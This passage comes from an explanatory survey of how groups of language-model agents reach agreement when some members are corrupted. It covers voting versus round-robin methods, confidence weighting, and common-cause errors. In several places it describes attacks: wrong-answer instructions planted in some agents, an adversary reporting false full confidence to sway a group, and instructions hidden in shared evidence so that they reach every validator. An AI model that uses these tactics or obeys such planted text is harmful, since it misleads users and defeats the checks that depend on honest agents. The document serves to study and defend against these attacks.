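The main experiments used five models and six sets of questions on mathematics, logic and keeping track of objects. Each group had five agents running the same model, and one to four of them were corrupted with an extra sentence expressing confidence in a particular wrong answer. RRMaj beat voting by an average of 25.1 percentage points when three or four agents were corrupted, but the average difference was 0.1 points when one or two were.

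The contrast is clearest for Llama-3.3-70B on Track-7, a task that involves following seven objects through a series of swaps.

| Corrupted agents out of five | Voting | RRMaj |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 65.6% |

Voting collapses between two and three corrupted agents, as the one-half threshold predicts, while RRMaj loses about five points there.

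The experiments also included a stronger instruction, which ordered the corrupted agents to select the wrong answer and consider no other options. The table shows RRMaj's average lead over voting, in percentage points, across all models and question sets.

| Corrupted agents out of five | Mild instruction | Strong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
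| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

Under the strong instruction, RRMaj protects against a corrupted majority, but with two corrupted agents its accuracy is nearly 11 points below that of voting. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on a logic task, accuracy falls from 99.2% to 60.9%. The barrier theorem doesn't apply to methods that read content, such as RRMaj, but a similar trade-off appears. If a designer knows that either two or three agents will obey a strong instruction, RRMaj is the better choice only if the probability of three is at least 27%. *The Consensus Trap* likewise recommends RRMaj where a corrupted majority is plausible and ordinary voting as the default elsewhere.

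Reading each other's reasoning isn't enough on its own. In a *debate*, the five agents each wrote a complete answer, read all five, and wrote a revised one, and a vote decided between the revisions. Debate beat plain voting by only 4.0 points when a majority was corrupted and did 5.2 points worse when a minority was, even though it allowed twice as much text as RRMaj. Replacing the separate revisions with round-robin texts added 14.8 points when a majority was corrupted. An objection seems to help more while the agents are still working out an answer than after three of them have each written a full argument for the wrong one.

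Turn length matters for similar reasons. In groups of three with two corrupted agents, average accuracy was 9.6% with turns of 10 tokens, 33.8% with 150 or 300, and 32.3% with 500. Very short turns may end before an honest agent can finish a correction, and long ones let corrupted agents say more.

RRMaj's success doesn't appear to depend on an honest agent writing last and stating the answer. With three corrupted agents, Llama-4-Scout was right 71.7% of the time when an honest agent wrote the last turn and 70.8% when a corrupted one did.

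An honest minority can also correct a corrupted majority that runs a stronger model. In one mixed group of five, three corrupted agents ran Llama-3.3-70B and two honest ones ran the smaller Llama-3-8B. On 72 questions, voting was right 18.1% of the time and RRMaj 86.1%. Even in a mixed group of seven with only one honest agent, which ran the larger model, RRMaj was right 59.7% of the time and voting 22.2%.

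Adding texts to the final vote helps only if a single text is right often enough, as the jury theorem would suggest. Under the strong instruction, with three of five Llama-4-Scout agents corrupted, one round-robin text was right 59% of the time and a vote over 40 texts was right 73% of the time. With four corrupted, accuracy fell from 40% for one text to about 34% for a vote over 40.

An honest agent can check the answers to all these tasks, which is probably essential. The label-swapping proof works because three votes for a wrong answer look exactly like three votes for a right one, whereas three arguments for a wrong answer to a maths problem usually contain an error that another agent can find. If corrupted members could argue for a wrong answer as well as honest members would if it were true, a reader would see the same text in both cases, and the proof would apply to arguments as well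 as votes. Such arguments seem much easier to write about a supplier's reputation than about an equation.

The evidence is also limited because the attacker's instruction stayed the same throughout, so no corrupted agent could change its tactics after reading a correction. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting errors, resisting planted instructions or, once corrupted, arguing for a wrong answer.

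### Agents that ignore the attacker

Some groups did well with plurality voting even when most of their agents had received the attacker's instruction. With three such agents out of five, the vote was still correct on 92.2% of Track-7 questions for Llama-4-Scout and on 92.2% of a set of school maths problems for Qwen3-30B. If all three had always given the attacker's answer, the vote would have been wrong on every question.

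This is because agents don't always obey a corrupting prompt. When all five agents received the mild instruction, groups running Qwen3-30B still answered 51% to 75% of questions correctly, depending on the task, while groups running Llama-3.3-70B answered at most 15% correctly.

The *nominal* corruption ratio is the share of members that the attacker has reached, for example with a planted instruction. The *effective* ratio is the share that behave as the attacker wants on a given question. The voting threshold applies to the effective ratio, but experiments usually report the nominal one.

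If three of five agents receive the instruction, each obeys it independently with probability c, and every other answer is correct, the vote fails only when all three obey. The probability of this is c³, which is 73% when c = 0.9 and 12.5% when c = 0.5. If four agents receive the instruction, the vote fails when at least three obey, which happens 31% of the time when c = 0.5. Real agents that share a model and an instruction probably tend to obey on the same questions, so these figures only show how quickly disobedience weakens an attack.

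The effective ratio can change while the nominal ratio stays the same. Under voting with three corrupted agents, replacing the mild instruction with the strong one cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the school maths problems from 92.2% to 28.9%, and Llama-4-Scout's from 80.5% to 4.3%. A group that seems to survive 60% corruption may therefore do so only because the prompt was weak.

With Qwen3-30B, RRMaj beat voting by an average of only about one point under the strong instruction with three corrupted agents. The shared text therefore doesn't always help much when a group's vote has failed.

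### Weighting members unequally

If honest members carry more weight than corrupted ones, a minority can outvote a majority. Suppose the average weight is h for honest members and c for corrupted ones, and each side backs a single answer. The correct answer wins if (1 − ρ)h > ρc, which is the same as

ρ < h/(h + c)

If six of seven members are corrupted, the honest member needs more weight than the other six combined. This is easy to arrange if the designer knows whom to trust. Otherwise the designer must set the weights some other way, and an attacker who can influence them may gain more from that than from extra votes.

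CP-WBFT, the method in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, derives weights from confidence. In its prompt-level version, each agent states a confidence between 0 and 1 along with its answer. In its hidden-level version, a small trained classifier uses the numbers inside the agent's model to estimate whether the answer is right. Each agent then adopts the answer of a neighbour with higher confidence than its own. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

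Because the rule averages confidence instead of adding it up, one very confident agent can beat six less confident ones. This is how CP-WBFT can succeed when six out of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. In the hidden-level version, the single honest agent was right and the other six were wrong on all ten maths questions. When every agent could communicate with every other, all seven finished with the right answer each time. The same happened on ten questions about whether a request is safe to answer.

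The six faulty agents, however, ran a weaker model with the same ordinary prompts as the honest agent, and nobody told them to lie about their answers or confidence. The researchers also picked the questions to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier can pick out a right answer among honest mistakes, which is useful but much easier than surviving a Byzantine majority. Even this result may not hold on a larger set of questions, because the classifiers judged only about 85% of maths answers correctly in separate tests.

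In the prompt-level version, agents counted as faulty often gave correct answers. With six faulty agents out of seven on a fully connected network, 70% of the agents' first answers to the maths questions were already correct. Even if the honest agent was always right, about 65% of the faulty agents' answers must have been right too. On the safety questions, only 26% of the first answers were correct, and the method raised this to just 30%. In some sparser networks it made the agents less accurate.

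*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* also claims that language-model agents show "stronger skepticism" towards wrong messages than traditional agents do. The evidence comes from a pilot comparison without confidence weights. Groups of traditional agents, whose answers the researchers supplied directly, failed when more than two or three of the seven agents were malicious. Groups of language models often reached the right answer even with six malicious agents. But those six were again weaker models that often answered correctly, so the two groups did not face the same attack. In the fully connected network, 63% of the language models' first answers to the maths questions were right, so the group needed little scepticism to end with a correct majority.

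The results on the safety questions don't establish that language models are more sceptical, even though accuracy in the same network rose from 27% to 74% after the agents exchanged answers. All ten questions were harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, so the right response was always to answer. Agents that became more willing to answer after reading their neighbours' replies would have improved just as much.

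### When an agent lies about its confidence

Confidence weighting is vulnerable if agents report their own confidence. Suppose six honest agents on a fully connected network give the correct answer with confidence 0.9, and one corrupted agent gives a wrong answer with confidence 1.0. All six adopt the wrong answer in the first step, whereas plurality would have chosen the right one by six votes to one. Unless honest agents also claim complete certainty, one corrupted agent can mislead a group of any size n, so the failure threshold is 1/n.

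*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested this attack on 30 commonsense questions. Each group had four honest agents running GPT-5, two honest agents running the weaker GPT-4o, and one adversary. The adversary repeated a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and always reported confidence 1.0. Under CP-WBFT on a fully connected network, the agents' mean accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. These means include the adversary, so the mean accuracy of the six honest agents fell from about 80% to 17%.

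The paper proposes *Self-Anchored Consensus* as an alternative, in which the receiver of an answer decides how far to trust it. In each round, an agent does the following:

1. It receives its neighbours' current answers.
2. It works through the problem itself and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, including its own.
3. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
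4. It writes a new answer after reading the remaining ones and their scores, and may keep its old answer.

This resembles the trimming filter for numbers, except that agents discard only from the bottom. If a reliable agent has at most F faulty neighbours, any answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. To keep an answer that scored lower than every reliable agent's, including its own, it would have to discard F answers that scored no higher, and all F + 1 would have to come from faulty neighbours. The network also needs to be (F + 1)-robust, so that discarding messages doesn't split the group.

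In the same commonsense test, mean accuracy was 69.5% both before and after six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus. Agents do not read each other's claims of confidence, so a false claim has no effect. But the guarantee concerns the receiver's scores, which may be wrong. According to the paper, an overconfident agent with a wrong answer can give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and discard them.

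A stronger model doesn't fix confidence weighting. In a test on competition mathematics, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. The honest agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under CP-WBFT, which weights votes by confidence, and to 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. Four of the seven first answers were always correct, so a plurality vote on them would have been right every time, and the exchange between agents could not have improved accuracy.

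Self-Anchored Consensus also hasn't been tested against a corrupted majority. Its tests included at most three faulty agents out of seven, even counting weak honest agents as faulty. Receiver-side scoring could in principle protect one honest agent among six corrupted ones, since the agent can always keep its own answer. But a user outside the group would see one right answer and six wrong ones without knowing which agent to believe, so protecting honest agents doesn't guarantee that the user gets the right answer.

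The three methods make quite different assumptions about corrupted members.

| Method | What corrupted members did in the tests | What the tests left out | Largest corrupted share in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRMaj in *The Consensus Trap* | Received a fixed instruction favouring one wrong answer | Changing tactics, taking extra turns, altering earlier text | 6 of 7 |
| CP-WBFT in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* | Gave a weaker model's ordinary answers | Deliberately false answers or confidence | 14 of 15 |
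| Self-Anchored Consensus in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* | Repeated an irrelevant answer and claimed full confidence | Answers designed to earn high scores, a corrupted majority | 3 of 7 |

None of these results contradicts a theorem. The majority barrier applies only to rules that use labels alone and treat all members alike, whereas RRMaj uses content and CP-WBFT uses confidence. The one-third limit for unsigned messages applies to agreement when corrupted members can send conflicting messages to different members and otherwise act as harmfully as possible. The corrupted agents in the RRMaj and CP-WBFT tests did not behave this way.

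The false-confidence test doesn't settle whether the hidden-level version works, in which a classifier examines the model's internal state. An attacker who controls only an agent's prompt can't directly set the classifier's score. A trusted operator who runs all the models could therefore use such a classifier, provided it still works on a model told to defend a wrong answer. The hidden-level version offers no protection against an attacker who runs the agent's computer, because that attacker can report any numbers.

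### Returning more than one answer

A rule can also survive a corrupted majority by returning several answers and guaranteeing only that one of them is correct. In 2017, Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant introduced this idea to machine learning as *list-decodable learning*. In their setting, a share α of the data comes from the source of interest and the rest may be anything. The learner must return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is accurate. The list's length may depend on α but not on the amount of data.

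To apply this idea to votes, let α = 1 − ρ be the honest share. If all honest members give the correct answer, it receives at least αn votes, so the rule returns a list of every answer with at least αn votes. The list has at most 1/α answers, because each needs at least a fraction α of the votes. With 60% of the members corrupted, the list has at most two answers, and with 80% it has at most five.

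No rule can guarantee a shorter list in general. Suppose 80 of 100 members are corrupted and the votes split evenly between five answers, 20 each. Any of the five blocks could be the honest one, so a rule that left out one answer would fail if that block were honest. This applies even to a rule that treats members differently, unless it uses some information about who is honest. By the same reasoning, no rule can safely return a single answer when half the members are corrupted, since the votes could split 50-50 between two answers.

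Mistakes by honest members make the list longer. If they are right with probability p in a large group, the correct answer gets a share of about p(1 − ρ), so the rule must include answers with fewer votes. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 60%, the share is 32% and the list may have three answers instead of two. (A real rule would set the cut-off slightly lower still, to allow for chance.)

When the estimates are numbers, the rule finds clusters. Suppose all honest estimates lie within a distance r of the truth. The rule repeatedly picks and removes a group of at least αn estimates that all lie within r of some centre, until no such group remains. It then returns the centres, of which there are at most 1/α. At least one honest estimate must be in a picked group, because otherwise all the honest estimates would remain and form such a group themselves. That estimate lies within r of both the truth and its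 group's centre, so the centre is at most 2r from the truth.

Suppose four honest agents value some goods at 98, 99, 101 and 102 dollars when the true value is 100. Six corrupted agents answer 300, 301, 302, 303, 700 and 701. The median of all ten answers is 300.5. With α = 0.4 and r = 2, the rule finds one cluster around 100 and another around 301.5, and returns both centres. The two answers near 700 are too few to form a cluster. The corrupted agents can add a false centre to the list, but they can't remove the true one.

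Someone still has to choose an answer from the list, and that choice needs information that the corrupted members don't control. If the group chose by reusing the same votes, the two steps together would form a label-only rule that returns one answer, and the majority barrier would apply to it. Charikar and colleagues studied a related approach, *semi-verified learning*, in which a small set of trusted data makes it possible to learn from a much larger untrusted set.

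A group of agents can often use a trusted check instead. A program can substitute each candidate into an equation or run proposed code against tests, and a clerk can phone the supplier about an invoice. This makes sense when checking a few candidates takes less work than finding the answer. With a perfect check, the group doesn't need an estimate of ρ. It can test every proposed answer, and it succeeds as long as at least one honest member has found the right one.

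If the check is imperfect, the attacker tries to find a wrong answer that passes instead of trying to win votes. If each wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others, and the list contains four wrong answers, at least one passes about 19% of the time. An attacker who knows the check's weak points can succeed much more often. The check must also be protected from the attacker, since an attacker who controls it can choose any answer on the list.

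## How does a shared manipulation produce confident false agreement?

An attacker can mislead every member of a group at once if they all rely on the same source. Suppose the seven payment agents check each invoice against one supplier database, and a thief changes a bank account number in it. Each agent finds that the number on the thief's invoice matches the database and votes to approve the payment. The server counts seven votes to none, even though every agent followed the voting procedure and reasoned correctly from what it read.

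The vote count makes the error look well supported. Seven votes would be strong evidence if each agent had confirmed the account in a different way, such as by phoning the supplier or checking old payments, but all seven relied solely on the same database entry. Agents that discuss their answers can also pass errors to each other, but these agents didn't need to communicate to make the same error.

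Planted instructions can spread the same way as false facts. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which several validator agents review a proposed change to a company's cloud systems before it takes effect. An attacker can hide instructions in the proposal or its attached evidence. The validators must read both to judge the change, so the instructions reach all of them. A model flaw can have the same effect without an attacker, since seven copies of a model that misreads a date format will all misread it.

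In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu require all members to judge the same package of evidence, so that votes based on different evidence are not counted together. But this also means that any poisoned source reaches every member. They warn that shared evidence can matter more than differences between models, because an outdated snapshot or a faulty tool can lead models that would otherwise disagree to the same conclusion.

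The server receives the same votes whether a thief planted the false account number or a clerk mistyped it. All the agents are corrupted in the first case, so f is seven, but in the second they are honest members with a common-cause error, so f is zero.

### Byzantine members may collude

The classical theorems assume that at most f members are corrupted. They don't require faults to be independent, and the proofs of the one-third limit let a single adversary control all f corrupted members and plan everything they send. People sometimes mistakenly explain failures caused by a shared manipulation by claiming that the theorems assume independent faults. For instance, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, by He and Yu, states that classical Byzantine fault tolerance "assumes independent node failures". Their later paper correctly states that Byzantine participants "may coordinate or collude".

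The assumption of independence usually enters when a designer chooses f, the number of corrupted members a protocol can tolerate. Suppose each of ten members has a 5% chance of being corrupted. If these chances are independent, more than three members are corrupted only about 0.1% of the time, so a protocol that tolerates three seems safe. If there is also a 1% chance that one poisoned document corrupts all ten, the number of corrupted members exceeds three at least ten times as often. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply in those cases because it assumes that at most three members are corrupted.

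The theorems also don't guarantee a correct decision, as the forged invoice showed. He and Yu prove that no rule based only on members' identities and votes can guarantee one if honest errors are unrestricted. Members could cast the same votes when they are all right about a valid proposal and when they are all wrong about an invalid one, so a rule that accepts the valid proposal must also accept the invalid one.

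### When unanimity becomes a warning

Suppose nine members answer a yes-or-no question for which both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each member is right with probability 0.8, and all nine answer yes. If they err independently, nine yes votes have probability 0.8⁹ when yes is correct and 0.2⁹ when it is wrong. The odds that yes is correct are therefore

(0.8/0.2)⁹ = 4⁹ = 262,144 to 1

Suppose a common cause makes all nine members wrong on 5% of questions, while on the other 95% they err independently as before. The probability of nine correct votes is 0.95 × 0.8⁹, or 0.1275. The probability of nine wrong votes is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁹, which is almost exactly 0.05. The odds that the unanimous answer is correct fall to about 2.5 to 1.

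One member's vote would be better evidence, because it is right 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.8), which gives odds of about 3.2 to 1. The table shows the odds that a unanimous answer is correct for different group sizes and probabilities of the common cause.

| Probability of the common cause | Three members agree | Nine members agree | Twenty members agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 | 262,144 to 1 | 1.1 trillion to 1 |
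| 0.1% | 57 to 1 | 134 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 1% | 28 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 5% | 8.4 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 1 to 4.6 |

In the last row, a unanimous answer is most likely to be right with three members, and with fourteen or more it is more likely to be wrong than right. Without the common cause, twenty members who are each right 80% of the time all answer correctly on only about 1.2% of questions. The common cause makes them unanimously wrong on 5%, so it is the more likely explanation when all twenty agree.

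More accurate members reduce this problem, because unanimity is then less surprising. If each of the twenty is right 99% of the time when the common cause is absent, their agreement gives odds of about 16 to 1 that the answer is right. But no number of members, however accurate, can raise the odds above (1 − c)/c, where c is the probability of the common cause. This limit is 19 to 1 when c is 5%.

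A dissenting vote can make the majority's answer more credible. If a common cause would mislead all nine members, a vote of eight yes and one no rules it out, and the odds for yes are then 4⁷, or 16,384 to 1. A real common cause may miss someone, but even if it misleads each member with probability 0.98, the odds are about 37 to 1 after a vote of eight to one and only 3 to 1 after a unanimous vote.

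Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect as a hidden failure state. In one example, a Roman pot found in Britain may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory tests the clay for an element typical of British pots, and each test is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. After five positive tests, the probability that the pot is British is about 95%. After twenty, it is about 62%, and with more positive tests it approaches 50%.

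The probability stops at 50% because a contaminated pot is equally likely to test positive whatever its origin. In the nine-member example, the common cause always produces the wrong answer, so enough agreement makes the answer more likely to be false than true. A poisoned document is closer to the nine-member example, because the attacker chooses which answer it supports. Gunn and colleagues also note that if contaminated tests still carry a little information, confidence first falls and then rises again as results accumulate.

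They applied the same analysis to witnesses in identity parades. Using error rates from an earlier experiment, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased parade, such as one where the suspect stands out, a witness picks out the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of parades are biased and guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

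Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, acquitted defendants whom all the judges had found guilty.

### Why correlation is not enough

Statisticians often describe dependence between members by the *pairwise correlation* r of their errors. It is 0 if two members err independently and 1 if they always err together. When every pair has correlation r, the average of n votes varies 1 + (n − 1)r times as much as it would with independent votes. The group therefore averages out errors only as well as

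n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent members would. This is the *effective number of votes*. With r = 0.3, nine members are worth about 2.6 independent ones and 100 are worth about 3.3. However large the group becomes, the effective number stays below 1/r.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out the corresponding limit on accuracy for groups of language models. In their model of true-or-false questions, each member has a hidden score that combines the question's difficulty, which affects everyone, with the member's own luck. A member errs when its score is too low. Adding members averages out the luck but leaves the difficulty unchanged. If each member is right with probability α and any two hidden scores have correlation λ, the error rate of a very large group settles at

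Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√λ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Members who are right 80% of the time would have an error rate close to zero in a large group if they were independent. With λ = 0.3 the error rate can't fall below 6.2%, and with λ = 0.5 it can't fall below 11.7%, even if the group combines its votes in the best possible way.

This formula assumes that difficulty follows a normal distribution. Correlation alone doesn't determine how often many members fail together, as two panels of nine show. The first is the panel above, where a common cause makes everyone wrong on 5% of questions and each member is right 80% of the time on the other questions. The second has no such cause, but half the questions are hard. Each member is right 58.6% of the time on hard questions and 93.4% on easy ones, and members err independently on any given question.

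Members of both panels are right 76% of the time overall. Both panels have a pairwise correlation of 1/6, so each has about 3.9 effective votes. But the panels differ greatly in how often large groups of their members are wrong together.

| Members who are wrong together | Panel with a common cause | Panel with hard and easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least five | 6.9% | 14.9% |
| At least seven | 5.0% | 1.5% |
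| All nine | 5.0% | 0.02% |

The panel with the common cause does better under a majority vote. The other panel is much safer if a wrong approval would be a disaster and the designer requires seven or nine votes. Raising the requirement from five votes to nine almost eliminates false approvals in that panel but hardly reduces them in the panel with the common cause. A designer who knew only the members' accuracy and correlation couldn't tell which panel they had.

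He and Yu make the same point about members who approve an invalid action. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority vote can still be more accurate than a single member when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation stays below a certain limit. Both panels in the table are more accurate than a single member, at 93.1% and 85.1% against 76%. But such a result doesn't show how often all the members will be wrong together.

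### Programs written separately

Engineers tried to avoid common-cause errors long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and takes a vote on their outputs. The method works best if teams that don't communicate make different mistakes.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, and several never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent.

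This result shows that a designer can't calculate the reliability of a vote among separately developed versions by multiplying the versions' failure rates, because programmers who have never met can still find the same part of a problem difficult. Separate development may still be useful, since a vote among several versions could be more reliable than a single version.

### How often language models share errors

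Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers often train them on similar text and sometimes build one model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
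|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than random choice would predict. Models agreed more if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

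Better models may therefore not make a panel's errors more independent. They make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones overlap more. Turkmen and colleagues describe one question from a medical set that a mixed panel with an average accuracy of 72% answered correctly. A panel of stronger models, averaging 81%, got it wrong because almost all of its GPT models made the same error.

Shared wrong answers also make plurality voting easier to attack. Suppose members are right 60% of the time on questions with four options, and three quarters of their mistakes fall on one tempting wrong option, with the rest split evenly between the other two. Two members who are both wrong then agree about 59% of the time, close to the rate on Helm. The correct answer leads the tempting one by 60% to 30% among honest votes. An attacker who controls 23% of a large panel can overturn this lead, compared with 32%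 if mistakes were evenly spread. (This assumes that members err independently and that every question is equally difficult.)

These agreement rates probably overstate how much the models' own flaws overlap. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose them more often than random guessing predicts. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the rates, because good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. This could help explain why accurate models seem to make the same mistakes.

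The same doubts apply to the most extreme cases. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the nine wrong options, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to all 37 models on some questions.

Kim and colleagues found that shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model judges another. When the judge and the judged model choose the same wrong answer, the judge marks it correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. Judges underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong.

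### When polling several models still works

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to voting because a user would have to know in advance which model was best, but a user with a good guess would have done better to ask that model alone.

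At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's conclusion that the group "knows" the answer but can't recover it by voting. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) also found that, across five benchmarks, combining many answers was not consistently more truthful than using a single answer, even with 25 times the compute. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, concludes that models often agree, but that their agreement doesn't reliably mean they are right.

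Polling different models can work well on other tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one model wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and a panel of different models helped choose between them. On every benchmark where scores weren't already near the maximum, the panel outperformed every other selection method that lacked access to the correct answers. On one benchmark, it chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for picking the model's own most frequent answer.

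*LLMs as a Jury* attributes this success to errors that were less correlated across models. It also includes a formula that predicts the panel's accuracy from its members' measured accuracy and shared errors. Over seven benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The formula includes a floor for shared errors, so even this favourable study doesn't assume the models are independent.

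Differences in the type of question may help reconcile these findings. Mistakes in a long calculation often lead to different answers, but a popular misconception leads many models to the same one, so asking more models mostly repeats it. A designer can't assume that a panel that works well on mathematics will work equally well on questions of fact.

### A separate limit for honest mistakes

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu add honest mistakes to the quorum rules for Byzantine members. Besides f, they use two further limits:

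- e is the largest number of honest members expected to endorse the same invalid proposal.
- u is the largest number of honest members expected to provide no usable vote for a valid proposal, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or misread it.

A quorum of q votes must then satisfy three conditions. An invalid proposal can collect at most f corrupted and e honest votes, so a false approval is impossible if

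q > f + e

Contradictory decisions are impossible under the same condition as before:

q > (n + f)/2

The limit e doesn't appear here because honest members never vote for both sides, however wrong they are. Finally, a valid proposal must be able to pass even if all corrupted members refuse to vote and u honest votes are unusable:

q ≤ n − f − u

Combining the third condition with each of the other two gives

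n > 2f + e + u and n > 3f + 2u

With e = u = 0, the second condition is the familiar n > 3f.

In a group of ten with two corrupted members, the quorum q must be greater than 6 to prevent contradictory decisions and greater than 2 + e to prevent false approvals. It can be at most 8 − u, so it can only be 7 or 8.

| Quorum q | Honest members who can endorse the same falsehood without passing it | Honest votes that can be unusable without blocking a valid proposal |
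|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 |

With a quorum of seven, four of the eight honest members can make the same mistake without passing an invalid proposal. If a designer counted those four as Byzantine instead, the group would need 3 × (2 + 4) + 1 = 19 members. Setting a separate limit for honest mistakes requires nine fewer members because honest members don't equivocate.

The guarantee depends on the values of e and u, which He and Yu define statistically. The number of honest false endorsements exceeds e with probability at most δ. Suppose the eight honest members have the same weakness as the panel above, with a common cause that makes all of them wrong on 5% of invalid proposals and independent accuracy of 80% on the rest. If δ is 10%, then e is 4 and a quorum of seven is high enough. If δ is 1%, then e is 8, because the common cause occurs more often than δ allows. All ten members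 can then endorse a falsehood, so even requiring a unanimous vote offers no protection.

Such members would also block too many valid proposals. With a quorum of seven and two corrupted members who refuse to vote, at least seven of the eight honest members must approve. If each approves a valid proposal with probability 0.8, the proposal passes only about half the time, even without a common cause. The group needs much more accurate members to promise both safety and progress.

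He and Yu also prove that adding copies of the same model, which averages out independent mistakes, can't remove a common-cause error. If the copies can fill the quorum by themselves and some event makes them all endorse the same falsehood, the probability of a false approval is at least the probability of that event. For the common cause above, this *error floor* is 5%, whether the group has ten copies or a thousand.

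The designer can lower the floor by ensuring that no single shared failure can produce enough votes, together with those of the corrupted members, to reach the quorum. In the group of ten with a quorum of seven, at most four honest members may share a model, data source or other point of failure. If those four fail together and both corrupted members vote with them, the proposal gets only six votes. However, models with different names may share training data, and agents from different companies may all consult the same database. He and Yu therefore count diversity as useful only if measurements show that it reduces e or u.

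He and Yu's model is theoretical, and they report no deployment or experiment that tests its thresholds. They give a worked example that compares seven copies of one model with a mixed group of seven. Each group has one corrupted member. The copies have e = 5 and u = 2, and no quorum works. The mixed group has e = 2 and u = 1, and a quorum of five works. He and Yu made up these values to illustrate the calculation, so the example is not evidence that real mixed groups have this advantage. Measuring e for rare joint failures would also take a lot of data.

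*Semantic Quorum Assurance* reports some experimental evidence for its related design. He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 scenarios modelled on changes to cloud systems. The share of unsafe changes that passed fell from 18.5% with one validator to 0.3% with the full system. The full system also used vetoes and weighted votes, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from using different models. The experiment didn't test the quorum conditions derived above either.

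### The Holesky fork

In February 2025, a common-cause error split Holesky, a working test network where developers rehearsed changes to Ethereum before making them on the main network. Ethereum is a blockchain whose validators vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the deposited coins have supported it. On 24 February, the developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky.

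Validators can choose between several programs written by separate teams, partly so that a bug in one doesn't affect everyone. But three of these programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, were configured with the wrong address for the contract that handles validators' deposits on Holesky. Most validators relied on one of the three. When a block arrived that was invalid under the correct configuration, these programs accepted it, while two others, Erigon and Reth, rejected it. The network split into two branches, and most validators supported the invalid one.

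Correcting the address didn't immediately repair the network. Ethereum penalizes validators that cast certain kinds of conflicting votes, and many validators that had supported the invalid branch couldn't switch to the valid one without risking a penalty. Holesky finalized no blocks for about two weeks, until 10 March.

As far as anyone knows, no attacker was involved, so f was zero, and the validators on the invalid branch were honest and following their software. Using several programs didn't prevent the error, because three teams had made the same mistake, but it meant that some validators rejected the block, which exposed the problem at once. If every program had used the wrong address, the validators would have accepted the invalid block unanimously.

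## How do groups of language-model agents compare with the theoretical limits?

The one-third and one-half limits describe groups that run a suitable algorithm, but a group of language models often has only a prompt that describes the goal. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such groups reach agreement where it is theoretically possible.

### Agreeing on a number

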